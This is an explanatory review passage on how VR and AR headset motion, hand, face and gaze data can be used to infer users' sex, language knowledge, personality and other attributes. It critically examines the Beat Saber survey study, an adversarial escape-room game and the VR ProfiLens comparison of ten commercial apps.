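# Inferring Sex, Language Proficiency and Personality from Virtual and Augmented Reality Sensor Data

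## What immersive headsets record and what attribute inference means

A virtual reality (VR) headset replaces the wearer's view with a computer-drawn scene. Augmented and mixed reality devices add virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real room. Researchers call all of these extended reality (XR). They all have to track the wearer because the picture must shift when the head turns, so each session produces a long sequence of measurements called the sensor stream.

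Anyone who has a headset's sensor data can try to infer things the wearer never disclosed. Researchers call this attribute inference, or profiling. They have tried it on dozens of attributes, from height to political views, including sex, proficiency in a second language, and personality.

### The five kinds of movement

*SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on motion privacy in XR, sorts the recorded movement into five kinds: head, hands, eyes, face and full body.

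Immersive headsets have head and hand tracking in common. A basic VR set consists of a headset and two handheld controllers, and the system measures the position and rotation of each. Position takes three numbers, normally in metres. Rotation usually takes four, because software stores it as a quaternion, a four-number code for orientation in space. That makes seven numbers per object and 21 for the set. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users from Head and Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the device takes these readings between 60 and 144 times a second. At 144 readings a second, ten minutes of play yield about 1.8 million numbers.

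Many newer headsets can also track bare hands with cameras. Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) explain in *VR ProfiLens* that OpenXR, a standard that gives apps the same interface to different headsets, represents each hand as 26 joints, each with its own position and rotation. Two hands therefore produce 364 numbers per reading. For the face, the standard includes 64 expression elements, such as a puffed cheek or a jaw pushed sideways, which correspond to the movements of facial muscles.

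Eye trackers estimate the direction of gaze as an angle. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues, 2023) reports average errors of 1.08 and 1.23 degrees from two evaluations of one consumer headset, or roughly two centimetres on an object a metre away. Software can use the gaze direction to identify fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) and saccades (quick jumps between them). Some trackers also record blinks and the diameter of the pupil. Full-body tracking, which records a moving skeleton of joints, is the rarest of the five on consumer equipment because it usually needs a special suit or external cameras.

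An app needs the position and rotation of the head to draw the scene from the right viewpoint, and it needs hand tracking data to let the wearer grab or point at anything. In a multiplayer game, the app also sends these measurements to a server, which forwards them to the other players' devices so that they can draw the wearer's avatar. Users therefore cannot withhold these measurements if they want to take part.

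Meta left eye and face tracking off by default on its Quest Pro headset, which works without them, so Ibragimov and colleagues go too far for current hardware when they also call eye and face signals fundamental to XR. Users still have reasons to turn them on. Eye tracking allows foveated rendering, which saves processing power and battery by drawing fine detail only where the wearer is looking. Face tracking lets an avatar smile when the wearer does.

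### Raw and abstracted data

A headset usually turns its raw sensor input into measurements, which apps request through a programming interface (Munilla Garrido, Nair and Song, 2023). These measurements are called abstracted data. Apps do not normally receive the camera images themselves.

According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), software on the Quest Pro analyses images of the eyes to estimate where they are looking, then deletes the images. It keeps the gaze estimate, which Meta describes elsewhere as a set of numbered coordinates. Meta may process this estimate on the headset or on its own servers. Under Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025), the headset similarly converts images of the face into a set of generic expressions, such as a broad smile or a frown, and deletes the images.

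Deleting the images prevents iris photographs from being leaked later, but it does little against attribute inference, because the studies that infer attributes from headset data mostly start from the abstracted measurements. Jarin and colleagues chose abstracted data for *VR ProfiLens* because platforms and app developers can get it and because it seems less sensitive than it may be.

### Guessing who and guessing what

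Attribute inference differs from identification, which means working out which known person produced a recording. Both tasks can start from the same data. In *BehaVR*, Jarin, Cui and colleagues (2023) recorded body, eye, hand and face data while participants used 20 commercial VR apps. They then trained a model to identify which participant had made a given stretch of recording. For many apps it was right every time, and it needed only about 20 seconds of body or face data to reach up to 90% accuracy.

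For *VR ProfiLens*, members of the same group reused recordings from that project, collected more from the same people, and surveyed all 20 participants. This time they tested attribute inference by having a model predict a survey answer, such as the participant's gender, for people whose recordings were not used to train it.

Moving from identification to attribute inference can take very little technical change. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that a researcher can often keep the measurements and the learning method, and only replace the participant numbers in the training data with gender labels. An inference model, if it works, can expose strangers, whereas an identification model can only pick out people whose recordings its owner already has. A person who is never named can still have a guess about their sex or personality attached to their session.

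The accuracy expected from chance also differs. Random guessing picks the right person from a group of 20 only 5% of the time, but it picks the right one of two equally common answers 50% of the time. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be impressive in the first case and modest in the second.

### What counts as the right answer

A model of this kind learns from examples for which someone has already supplied the answer, called the label. The label is itself a measurement, and its quality limits what the model can learn.

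Studies that infer sex nearly always use participants' self-reports as labels. Nair and colleagues asked players of Beat Saber, a VR game in which the player slices flying blocks in time to music, "What is your sex?" and based their demographic questions on the United States census. Jarin and colleagues recorded gender. Sex and gender are different concepts, but a study that collects one self-reported answer and keeps two categories can hardly separate them.

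Second-language (L2) level is harder to measure. A researcher can give participants a language test or place them on a standard scale such as the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). The easiest method is to ask people to rate themselves, but some rate themselves more generously than others. The wording of the question also matters. Nair and colleagues asked players which languages they spoke fluently, in order of proficiency. From the answers, a researcher can learn which languages a player knows, but much less about how good the player's second language is.

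Personality research mostly relies on the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some studies reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability. Participants rate how well a series of short statements describes them, and the researcher combines the ratings into one score per trait. The scores are continuous, but many studies split them into two categories, for instance at the median. Two people with almost the same answers can then receive opposite labels. Jarin and colleagues, for example, treat introverts and extroverts as two classes.

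### How to score the guesses

Suppose a model guesses the sex of 100 people, of whom 80 are men and 20 are women. The table shows invented results.

| | Women (20) | Men (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Model guesses "woman" | 12 | 13 |
| Model guesses "man" | 8 | 67 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, here 12 plus 67 out of 100, or 79%. That is one percentage point below the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Guessing "man" every time, without using the data, would give 80%.

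Yet the model has learned something, since it found more than half of the women. Two other measures bring this out. Precision asks how many of the "woman" guesses were right, which is 12 out of 25, or 48%. Recall asks how many of the women the model found, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.53. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by labeling everyone a woman, which would give perfect recall but only 20% precision.

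F1 can mislead too, because it depends on which group is the target. If men are the target, the same table gives an F1 of 0.86, while always guessing "man" gives 0.89. An F1 score therefore means little without the group sizes. Nair and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers from each class, which puts the majority baseline at 50%. More than 80% of their survey respondents were male, so without that step a constant guess would have looked like a strong result.

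### From point lights to headsets

The idea that movement can reveal a person's sex is much older than the consumer headset. In *Recognizing the sex of a walker from a dynamic point-light display* (1977), Kozlowski and Cutting asked observers to judge from a few moving lights whether a walker was a man or a woman. Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski described how they made such displays in *A Biomechanical Invariant for Gait Perception* (1978). They wrapped reflective bicycle tape around the walkers' joints, shone bright lights on them, and filmed them from the side. They then raised the monitor's contrast and lowered its brightness until only patches of light at the shoulder, elbows, wrists, hip, knees and ankles were visible, which hid the walkers' clothes, hair and faces.

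Observers judged the walker's sex correctly 63% of the time from moving displays and 46% of the time from still images, which was no better than chance. Accuracy varied a lot between walkers, of whom there were only six. Observers were right about five of them in 62% to 81% of responses, but they mistook the sixth, a woman, for a man about two times in three. In further experiments, lights on the ankles alone were enough for observers to beat chance, though lights on the hip and shoulder worked best.

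In *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification*, Bobbert, Lemmens and Groeneveld (2023) question the view, held by many researchers for decades, that such results come from differences in how people move. They showed observers 12 walkers from the front, with the dots joined by lines so that they were immediately recognisable as a body. Observers identified sex correctly 73% of the time from films, and those who had seen the films first did just as well on still images, at 74%. Bobbert and colleagues conclude that motion mainly helps people recognise what the dots represent, and that they then identify sex mostly from body shape, particularly shoulder width. The test somewhat reduced the usefulness of motion, because the men and women were chosen to match in walking speed and step rate, which removes some of the natural difference in gait. Still, the finding is a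 useful reminder that "motion data" also contains information about body size and proportions.

A headset tracks less of the body than those cameras did. Nair and colleagues count three tracked points on a basic VR set and eight in the 1977 display, and they note that it was unclear whether the older findings would carry over. The 1977 walkers wore no light on the head, and a headset with two controllers has no sensor at the hip, shoulder, knee or ankle. The only points that roughly match are the hand controllers and the lights on the walkers' wrists. Unlike those walkers, headset users don't spend much of their time walking steadily in a straight line.

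In other respects the headset has the advantage. It measures in three dimensions and in real units, so its data include the height of a standing wearer's head above the floor, whereas the men and women in the 1977 study appeared the same size on the screen. A computer model can also learn from thousands of labelled recordings, while the human observers received no feedback on their answers. Nair and colleagues cite later laboratory work in which machine learning identified gender from gait with at least 83% accuracy.

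Research on headset data has grown quickly, but most of it is about identifying people. Ibragimov and colleagues found 134 papers on motion privacy in XR, the latest from July 2026, and 100 of them had appeared since August 2022. They class 62 as attacks, meaning papers that propose or test a way to extract private information. Of these, 49 are about recognizing people and only 8 are about demographics, which include age, race, income and education as well as sex. Forty of the attack papers use head movement, 28 use the hands, 28 the eyes, 3 the full body and 1 the face.

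The review has no separate categories for second-language level or personality. Its counts probably miss some relevant work, since Ibragimov and colleagues included only papers that deal with privacy. A team that predicts language level to improve a VR language course may use the same methods on the same kind of data without calling the result an attack.

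## How a movement recording becomes a guess about a person

Most studies use much the same method to turn sensor data into a guess about the wearer. Researchers record people moving, cut the recordings into short windows, and summarise each window in numbers. They label every window and train a model to predict the label from those numbers. They may then combine the model's guesses for many windows into one guess per person.

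### Windows and features

Jarin and colleagues used a common version of this procedure in their study of 20 people and ten commercial VR apps. Each participant supplied five to six minutes of data per app from each type of sensor, which the researchers cut into one-second windows.

The body-motion data consisted of 33 measurements at each moment: 21 position and rotation numbers for the headset and controllers, plus six numbers per controller for how fast it was moving and turning. The researchers then summarized each measurement over a one-second window by its maximum, minimum, mean, median and standard deviation (a measure of spread). This gave 33 × 5 = 165 numbers per window, compared with 2,376 in the raw data at 72 samples a second.

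Researchers call these summary numbers features, and many are easy to interpret. The maximum height of the headset is close to the wearer's standing height if they stand upright during that second. The standard deviation of a controller's position shows how much the hand moved. But the five statistics ignore the order of the readings, so a hand that rises and then falls gives the same numbers as one that falls and then rises through the same positions.

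Longer windows capture more of a movement, but a recording yields fewer windows. *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion* (Wang and McMahan, 2026) compares about 30 experiments on identifying people from XR motion. One-second windows with summary statistics are among the most common choices, but some experiments use windows of 20 or 33 seconds.

Every window gets the label of the person who produced it. If a participant reports being female, all of her windows from one app, about 300, are labeled female. This can make a dataset look much larger than it is, because 20 people supply thousands of windows but only 20 answers to each question. A model also can't learn to infer an attribute if everyone gives the same answer. Jarin and colleagues dropped physical disability because no participant reported one. For this and other reasons, they kept only 29 of their 48 attributes.

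### Two kinds of model

Jarin and colleagues fed their features to models built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the maximum headset height exceeds 1.65 metres, that ends in a guess. During training, a program chooses the tests that best separate the labels. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training data, so researchers usually combine many. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a random part of the data, and the forest returns the most common guess. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. With either method, researchers can measure how much each feature contributes to the guesses.

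Sequence models take the readings in their original order, so nobody has to choose features by hand. Nair and colleagues tried several for their study of Beat Saber players, along with a random forest, and found that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, worked best for most attributes. Its input is a series of frames, each made up of the 21 position and rotation numbers at one moment. The model converts every frame into 24 numbers and adds a code for the frame's place in the series. It then compares each frame with all the others, a step called self-attention, so it can use patterns spread over time, such as the rhythm of a swing. A final layer reduces everything to a single number, which determines which of two answers the model gives.

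A transformer can use timing information that summary statistics leave out. But it is hard to work out afterwards which part of the movement led to its guess, and Nair and colleagues say they could not easily do so for their own results.

### Changing the label

These steps are the same whatever the label means. Jarin and colleagues trace their five statistics to a 2020 Stanford study of identification, which recorded visitors to a science museum as they watched 360-degree videos. Nair, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report in *Truth in Motion* that the study's models correctly re-identified 95% of 511 visitors. Jarin and colleagues summarised movement in the same way, but used gender and other survey answers as labels instead of identity.

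*A-GE* (2026) describes a system that uses motion-sensor readings to check whether someone is above an age limit without seeing an identity document. To find out what else the readings reveal, the researchers trained new models on the same six-second windows to predict exact age, gender and handedness. The handedness model was right only 56.8% of the time, which is close to chance and much less accurate than the gender model.

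Changing the label changes what a model has to find. An identification model can use anything that stays the same in one person, including a habit that nobody else has, while an attribute model needs something shared by many people with the same label. The test has to change too, because an attribute model should be tested on people who were not in its training data.

*Truth in Motion* compares movement first to a fingerprint, which identifies its owner, and then to DNA, which also carries information about the owner's characteristics. The fingerprint is the better comparison so far. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) identified individual Beat Saber players among more than 50,000 with 94% accuracy. The survey study of players of the same game inferred sex with only 63% accuracy, even though there were just two possible answers.

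### The Beat Saber survey study

Nair and colleagues took the recordings for their survey study from BeatLeader, a website and game extension that ranks players' scores. When a player finishes a song, the extension uploads the score and a recording of the player's head and hand movements. BeatLeader publishes these recordings so that anyone can check that a score is genuine.

The researchers and BeatLeader's administrators used the site's Twitter and Discord accounts to invite players to take a survey. They received 1,006 responses between 15 April and 1 May 2023. Respondents linked their BeatLeader profiles, answered about 50 optional questions on topics such as demographics, health, body measurements, clothing and playing habits, and shared a technical report on their computers. Their only reward was an optional badge for their profiles.

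The researchers chose from the answers 50 attributes they thought movement might reveal, and turned each into a choice between two groups. For marital status, the groups were "never married" and everyone else. For measurements such as height, they usually left out people in the middle. Of the 838 respondents who gave their height, only 191 were included in the height test. The score therefore measures how well the model separates clearly shorter players from clearly taller ones, which is easier than estimating everyone's height.

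The researchers downloaded up to 100 recent recordings per player and used the first 1,024 frames of each as one window. At 60 to 144 frames a second, each window covers between 7 and 17 seconds of movement.

For each attribute, the researchers set aside 20 people from each group and split them between a validation set, used to choose the best version of the model, and a test set. Everyone else was available for training. They drew 10,000 training recordings for each group, reusing recordings when a group was small. Only 91 respondents were female, for example, so at most 71 women were available to train the model for sex. They repeated the process three to seven times per attribute with new random splits, producing 60 to 140 test predictions about players.

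The researchers used a binomial test to judge whether a score above the 50% baseline could be luck. It gives the probability p of getting at least K out of n verdicts right by tossing a fair coin:

p = [C(n, K) + C(n, K + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. For sex, the model was right in 63 of 100 guesses, and random guessing would do at least that well about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006). Nair and colleagues treated p below 0.01 as highly significant and p below 0.05 as moderately significant.

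The test assumes that the verdicts are independent, but the same person could appear in the test set in more than one repetition. Only 27 respondents had played another VR rhythm game, but the test for that attribute included 40 verdicts on them, so some must have been counted more than once. The published p-values are therefore probably somewhat too low. The researchers also tuned the model's settings on just two attributes, controller grip and sex. This may have inflated those two results, and the model might have predicted other attributes better with settings tuned for them.

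### What the model could and could not infer

The researchers report that predictions about players were highly significant for 33 of the 50 attributes, moderately significant for another 8, and not significant for the remaining 9. The table shows a selection.

| Type | Attribute | Accuracy per recording | Accuracy per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Controller grip | 85.9% | 91.7% |
| | Headset model | 66.9% | 76.7% |
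| | Desktop or laptop | 58.5% | 70.0% |
| | Windows version | 58.4% | 65.0% |
| | Processor brand | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| Body | Height | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| | Weight | 73.6% | 85.0% |
| | Foot length | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| | Wingspan | 59.9% | 68.8% |
| Experience | Hours of Beat Saber played | 67.7% | 78.3% |
| | Type of sport played | 59.1% | 75.0% |
| Background | Country | 60.3% | 81.7% |
| | Age | 64.9% | 78.3% |
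| | Marital status | 60.2% | 73.3% |
| | Income | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| | Languages | 56.5% | 65.0% |
| | Sex | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| | Political orientation | 53.5% | 58.0% |
| Health | Mental health condition or disability | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| | Physical health condition or disability | 54.5% | 62.0% |
| | Physical fitness | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| | Colour blindness | 50.4% | 52.0% |

The last column is higher because the researchers averaged the model's output over each player's 100 recordings. Averaging cancels out errors that vary from one recording to the next. If all errors were of that kind, a model that was right about sex in 56.5% of recordings would be right about roughly 90% of players after a majority vote over 100 recordings. The actual figure was 63%, so the model must have misjudged many of the same people repeatedly, an error that more recordings of them would not fix. The observers of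 point lights in 1977 similarly kept mistaking the same woman for a man.

The results per recording also make weak signals look more convincing than they are. The model predicted whether a player had recently had COVID-19 with 54.4% accuracy per recording, which was highly significant over 10,000 recordings. But those recordings came from at most 100 players, and the 55% accuracy per player could easily have been due to chance. The same happened with physical fitness and caffeine consumption. Results per player better indicate what the model could learn about a new person.

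Sex was one of the weaker positive results. Even if all 100 verdicts were independent, an accuracy of 63% would be compatible with a true value between about 53% and 72%. The result for political orientation is even less certain. Its published p-value is 0.044, but the formula above gives 0.067 for 58 correct verdicts out of 100, which would not be statistically significant.

The researchers predicted country much better than languages, at 81.7% against 65.0%. Neither result measures second-language proficiency, because they only tried to separate two groups of countries and two groups of languages. The survey did not include a personality questionnaire, so the study provides no evidence about the Big Five.

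With 50 attributes, a few would pass the test by luck, so Nair and colleagues also gave their trained models random inputs and compared the accuracies with those from the real recordings across all 50 attributes. Accuracy was higher on the real recordings (p < 0.0001). Taken together, the results are good evidence that movement carried information about the players, but this comparison cannot confirm that any particular attribute can be inferred.

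A model can also beat chance and still be far from accurate. *Truth in Motion*, which shares several authors with the survey study, reports that mental and physical disabilities "could clearly be discerned" from the recordings. That wording is too strong for accuracies of 63% and 62%, since guessing would give 50%.

### Three routes from movement to attribute

A model can guess an attribute correctly from the wearer's body measurements, from their style of movement, or from some other attribute that correlates with it. These often overlap, and the Beat Saber study was not designed to separate them, but some of its results fit one explanation better than the others.

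Body measurement is the most direct route, and it easily explains the result for height. It probably also explains the results for arm length and wingspan, since the distance between the controllers gives a lower limit on the wearer's reach. The results were worse for wingspan than for height, perhaps because Beat Saber players have little reason to stretch both arms out fully. The headset has no sensor for weight or foot length, but taller people tend to be heavier and have longer feet, so the model could have guessed both from height. Height could also contribute to the result for sex, since men are taller on average.

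Movement style is how someone swings, turns, and times an action. It is the most likely explanation for the results on playing time and sport, since practice changes how people move. It also includes how someone grips a controller, which changes the controller's angle and path. Jarin and colleagues found signs that both body size and movement style matter when they ranked their features. Maximum headset height was among the most important features for gender in several types of app, while the models for stress and anxiety relied more on head and controller rotation and on forward and backward movement.

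Correlation through another attribute is the only plausible route for many of the remaining results. Nair and colleagues suggest that their models may have guessed employment and marital status through age. Income could work the same way. Suppose a model guesses a player's age group correctly with probability a, and that age group and income group match in a share b of players. If the model simply turns its guess about age into a guess about income, and its errors about age are unrelated to income, its accuracy for income will be:

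accuracy = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The second part counts the cases in which a wrong guess about age happens to give the right income. Given the study's 78.3% accuracy for age, b would have to be about 0.83 to produce its 68.8% accuracy for income. That is plausible for this sample, because two-thirds of the players who gave their age were under 25, and 64% of those who answered the income question earned less than $10,000 a year. The study does not show how much of the income result is due to age.

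The model predicted a player's Windows version slightly better than their sex, even though body movement can hardly reveal an operating system directly. The signal may have come indirectly from the player's age or VR equipment, since players with newer computers may also have newer headsets. The researchers did not convert the recordings to a common frame rate, so 1,024 frames covered less time on headsets with higher frame rates, which could also have given the model a clue to the hardware.

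It is harder to explain how movement data reveals a player's country. Average height and popular headsets differ between countries, and taste in music may too. Beat Saber players can choose from over 100,000 user-made levels, each requiring a different series of movements. A model might therefore infer a player's country from movements that reflect the kind of song they prefer, rather than from a national style of movement.

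How a model infers a trait affects whom it misjudges and where it will work. A guess about income that rests on age will usually be wrong about a well-paid 20-year-old, and it will lose its value among people of similar age. Nair and colleagues consider the inferences worrying whatever their cause, and someone who only wants to target advertisements may not care how the model makes them.

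## How the task decides what a recording reveals

A recording contains only what the wearer did while the headset was on. Beat Saber players, for example, seldom stretch out both arms. If the game made them spread their arms for a second, the same equipment would measure their arm span almost directly.

Two groups of researchers have studied how the activity affects what a recording reveals. One built a game with tasks designed to draw out personal information. The other recorded people using ordinary commercial apps and compared how well a model could profile them in each app.

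### An escape room built to collect data

*Exploring the Unprecedented Privacy Risks of the Metaverse* (Nair, Munilla Garrido and Song, 2022) describes a VR escape room, a game in which the player solves a puzzle to leave each room. The game looked like an office building and had 24 puzzles, most of which the player finished by saying a password aloud. Many of the puzzles were disguised tests. Five rooms collected no data of interest and were there to hide the tests among harmless tasks. In one of these five rooms, the password was "Albert Einstein", the name of the physicist shown in three pictures.

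*Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (Nair, Munilla Garrido and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of a VR game that began with 30 players and was later extended to 50. In 10 to 20 minutes of play, the researchers collected more than 25 attributes per person, including details of the room and the computer. They checked their inferences against tape measurements, paper tests and questionnaires. The accuracies below come from the first 30 players unless stated otherwise.

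To measure wingspan, the game shows four stick figures in different poses, and the player copies each one to uncover a letter of the word "cave". One figure holds both arms straight out to the sides, so a player who copies it holds the two controllers roughly a wingspan apart. The estimate was within 7 cm of the true wingspan for 86% of players.

At the next wall, players do a series of squats, each of which uncovers two letters of "motivation". The headset's height over time gives the depth of each squat. Nair and colleagues noticed that players who sank by less than a quarter of their height tended to be unfit, and used this rule to detect low fitness with 90% accuracy. They could not tell moderate fitness from high. They seem to have chosen the cut-off using the same players they tested it on, so the accuracy would probably be somewhat lower for new people.

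The test for colour blindness uses a row of monitors that spells "daisy" in the coloured dots opticians use to test colour vision. Someone with red-green colour blindness can read only the second and fourth letters, "as". Either word opens the door, so players have no reason to suspect they are being tested. The test classified every player correctly.

For language, the room displays the word "apple" in Hindi, Mandarin, French, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Players tend to face the word they can read as they say the password, so the direction they face shows which language they recognise. The researchers inferred this from the headset's position, without eye tracking. Among players who spoke more than one language, the puzzle identified a non-English language they spoke at conversational level or better in 88% of cases.

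However, reading one common noun takes very little skill, so the puzzle can distinguish people who read some Russian from people who read none, but not beginners from fluent speakers. To measure proficiency, a developer would need a series of harder words or sentences. The 88% also covers only multilingual players, so it doesn't show how often the puzzle would wrongly indicate that someone who speaks only English knows another language, perhaps because they remember the French word from school.

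Several other rooms reproduce parts of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The player counts down from 100 in sevens, names animals, recalls earlier passwords and gives today's date. For 81% of players, the total score was within one point of their score on the paper version, and the same players passed both versions.

The designer of these puzzles knows in advance what each response means, so many of the tests, unlike the trained models in the Beat Saber study, need no labelled examples and work on the first person who plays. A comparison with the Beat Saber results suggests that the puzzles also reveal attributes that ordinary play barely reveals.

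| Attribute | What the escape-room player does | Escape-room result | Beat Saber result (accuracy per player) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | Copies a figure with outstretched arms | Within 7 cm for 86% | 68.8% |
| Physical fitness | Copies a series of squats | 90% accuracy for low fitness | 55.0% |
| Colour blindness | Reads letters made of coloured dots | 100% accuracy | 52.0% |
| Languages | Looks for a readable word among eight | Right for 88% of multilingual players | 65.0% |

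The two result columns use different measures and different people, so the size of each gap means little. But for fitness and colour blindness, the Beat Saber model did no better than chance even with up to 100 recordings per player, while one short escape-room puzzle was enough to infer each. In discussing their own results, Nair and colleagues argue that the privacy risk of VR comes from the display as well as the sensors, because a developer who controls everything the wearer sees can steer what the wearer does. They did not have the same people play an ordinary game, so their argument rests on reasoning and on comparisons like this one.

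Some attributes, such as height, can be inferred without a hidden test. The player only has to stand up, and the estimate was within 5 cm for 70% of players and within 7 cm for all. Other attributes can't be inferred accurately whatever the task. For example, the researchers could usually tell which of a player's arms was longer, but their estimates of each arm's length were almost unrelated to the true lengths, because no sensor marks the point between the shoulders from which to measure.

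### Guesses that needed more than movement

The study's most quoted results are demographic, and they provide little information about movement. Nair and colleagues inferred gender with 100% accuracy from voice, height, wingspan and the distance between the pupils. Voice alone was enough to classify 29 of the 30 players correctly (97%), so the body measurements could have corrected only one error. Because 24 of the players were men, always guessing "man" would have been right 80% of the time. The 97% accuracy for handedness likewise equals the share of players who were right-handed, so always guessing "right-handed" would have done just as well.

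The researchers also report guessing every player's age to within one year from near vision, reaction time, height, cognitive score and the time taken to finish the game. People of the same age differ so much on all five measures that this precision is unlikely to hold for the wider public. With 50 players, Nair and colleagues again report almost perfect accuracy, this time to within a year and a half. They add that no player was in both the training and test data, which rules out the possibility that the model was recognising players it had been trained on, but the sample is still small.

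The escape room is good evidence of what a developer could do on purpose, but not that any developer does it. Researchers listened for the passwords and pressed a key to move players on, though a commercial game could use speech recognition instead. They also asked players to take off their glasses or contact lenses before the eyesight tests, which a commercial game could not easily do.

In another respect the study may understate the danger, because its players had reason to look for the tricks. They knew that the game would collect personal information and had been told the broad categories, though not the exact attributes. Even so, none of the 50 could name more than three of the attributes afterwards. People who play a game at home for fun would presumably notice less.

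### Ten ordinary apps

Jarin and colleagues, who published *VR ProfiLens* in January 2026, took the opposite approach and left the apps as they were. They picked ten from the 100 most played on SteamVR, a large platform for VR games, and sorted them into seven groups by what the player does:

- social: Rec Room and VRChat
- flight: DCS World and X-Plane 11
- interactive navigation, which mostly means handling objects: Job Simulator and Tabletop Simulator
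- rhythm: Beat Saber
- shooting: No Man's Sky
- archery: Elven Assassin
- knuckle-walking: Gorilla Tag, in which players move like a gorilla, using their arms

Four of the seven groups contain only one game, so a difference between "rhythm" and "archery" is a difference between Beat Saber and Elven Assassin.

The 20 participants used each app on a Quest Pro, first with controllers and then with bare hands. Jarin and colleagues recorded four groups of sensor data: body motion (from the headset and controllers), hand joints, facial expressions and gaze. They trained separate models for each of the 29 attributes and each sensor group.

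The researchers split the participants into five sets, trained the models on four, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until every set had served as the test. No participant's data was used for both training and testing in the same round, so the scores measure how well the models guess about people they weren't trained on. However, each one-second window counts as a separate guess. One participant contributes hundreds of guesses per app, and the scores do not show how many of the 20 people the models got right overall.

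The table gives the F1 scores for gender, in percent, beside the height scores. Height is a number, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within 5 cm of the true height.

| App group | Gender from body motion | Height from body motion | Gender from hand joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 94 | 100 | 75 |
| Archery | 92 | 90 | 67 |
| Shooting | 90 | 90 | 61 |
| Social | 85 | 80 | 73 |
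| Knuckle-walking | 78 | 69 | 87 |
| Interactive navigation | 75 | 52 | 75 |
| Flight | 65 | 44 | 75 |

The first two columns fall in the same order. The model guessed gender better where it could also estimate height. Jarin and colleagues attribute this to posture, since people stand upright to play Beat Saber but sit in a virtual cockpit and lean forward to walk like a gorilla. The explanation also fits the importance of headset height in their gender models.

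Hand-joint data does not follow this pattern. It did best in Gorilla Tag, where body motion did rather badly, and it also beat body motion in the flight simulators. The models for gender and other demographic attributes relied mostly on joint positions, which reflect hand size whether the wearer is standing or sitting. Sitting therefore hides only one of the clues to a person's gender.

### Does the app bring out the matching attribute?

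Jarin and colleagues conclude more broadly that each app exposes the attributes related to what people do in it. Some results fit this conclusion. Their models detected fear of heights with an F1 of 81 in the flight simulators and only 59 in Beat Saber. But the F1 was also 81 in the interactive navigation apps, where players handle office objects and move chess pieces, which have no obvious connection to fear of heights.

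Social media use is a clearer counterexample to the idea that apps expose matching attributes. Body motion predicted it with a score of 75 in the social apps, against 90 in both Beat Saber and the archery game. The seven app groups also rank in the same order by score for social media use as for gender and height. The most likely explanation is that heavy and light users among these 20 people happened to differ in height or gender, and that the model relied on that difference. In another group of 20, the link could disappear or reverse.

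An app can affect a guess in two ways. It can prompt behaviour related to the attribute, as the squats in the escape room did, or it can make the wearer stand up, which reveals their height and any attributes correlated with it in that sample. A single score does not show which happened, but comparing scores for the same attribute across apps gives at least a hint.

### Personality and the other sensors

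Four of the 29 attributes relate to personality: introversion, openness, emotional stability and whether people are organised. The researchers dropped conscientiousness, the trait closest to being organised, because it correlated strongly with another attribute. All four labels come from participants' own answers, sorted into two classes.

The next table shows the published F1 scores averaged over the seven app groups, with the range in brackets for body motion. It includes gender for comparison.

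| Attribute | Participants in each class | Body motion | Hands | Face | Gaze | Body and face | Body, face and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 11 men, 9 women | 83 (65–94) | 73 | 71 | 61 | 85 | 85 |
| Introversion | 9 introverts, 10 extroverts | 53 (45–65) | 66 | 62 | 56 | 69 | 64 |
| Openness | 12 open, 8 neutral | 67 (62–71) | 72 | 78 | 53 | 77 | 80 |
| Emotional stability | 10 stable, 9 unstable | 71 (53–78) | 73 | 72 | 48 | 82 | 82 |
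| Organised | 16 organised, 4 not | 86 (70–95) | 83 | 85 | 56 | 89 | 86 |

Body motion barely predicted introversion. It scored only 55 in the social apps, where one would expect introverts and extroverts to behave differently. Its best score, 65, came from the flight simulators, which give users little chance to socialize. Face and hand data did better in the social apps, scoring 70 and 72 respectively.

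The published F1 scores for predicting whether participants are organised range from 70 to 95, which could be poor or good. Jarin and colleagues report no majority baseline and do not say whether the score treats one answer as the target or averages over both. Because 16 of the 20 participants called themselves organised, labelling everyone organised would score 89 if "organised" is the target and 44 if the score is an average. Openness scores are similarly uncertain, since a constant guess could score 75, higher than any app group's score from body motion. The researchers rate every score of 80 or above as high risk, regardless of class sizes.

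Combining sensors helped most with emotional stability. Body motion and face data each averaged a little over 70, and together they reached 82. For openness, the combination scored well above body motion alone but no higher than face data alone. For gender, adding face data helped mainly where body motion had been weak. It raised the score from 65 to 75 in the flight simulators but lowered it from 92 to 86 in the archery game. Jarin and colleagues report gains of 8 to 30% for fear of heights, motion sickness and several interests and behaviours.

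Adding gaze as a third source changed little, and the average for introversion fell. The physical fitness row in the table probably contains a copying error, because its scores from all three sources are identical, in all seven app groups, to the scores from gaze alone. If they were correct, adding gaze would have cut the score in the archery game from 95 to 38.

### From the laboratory to the living room

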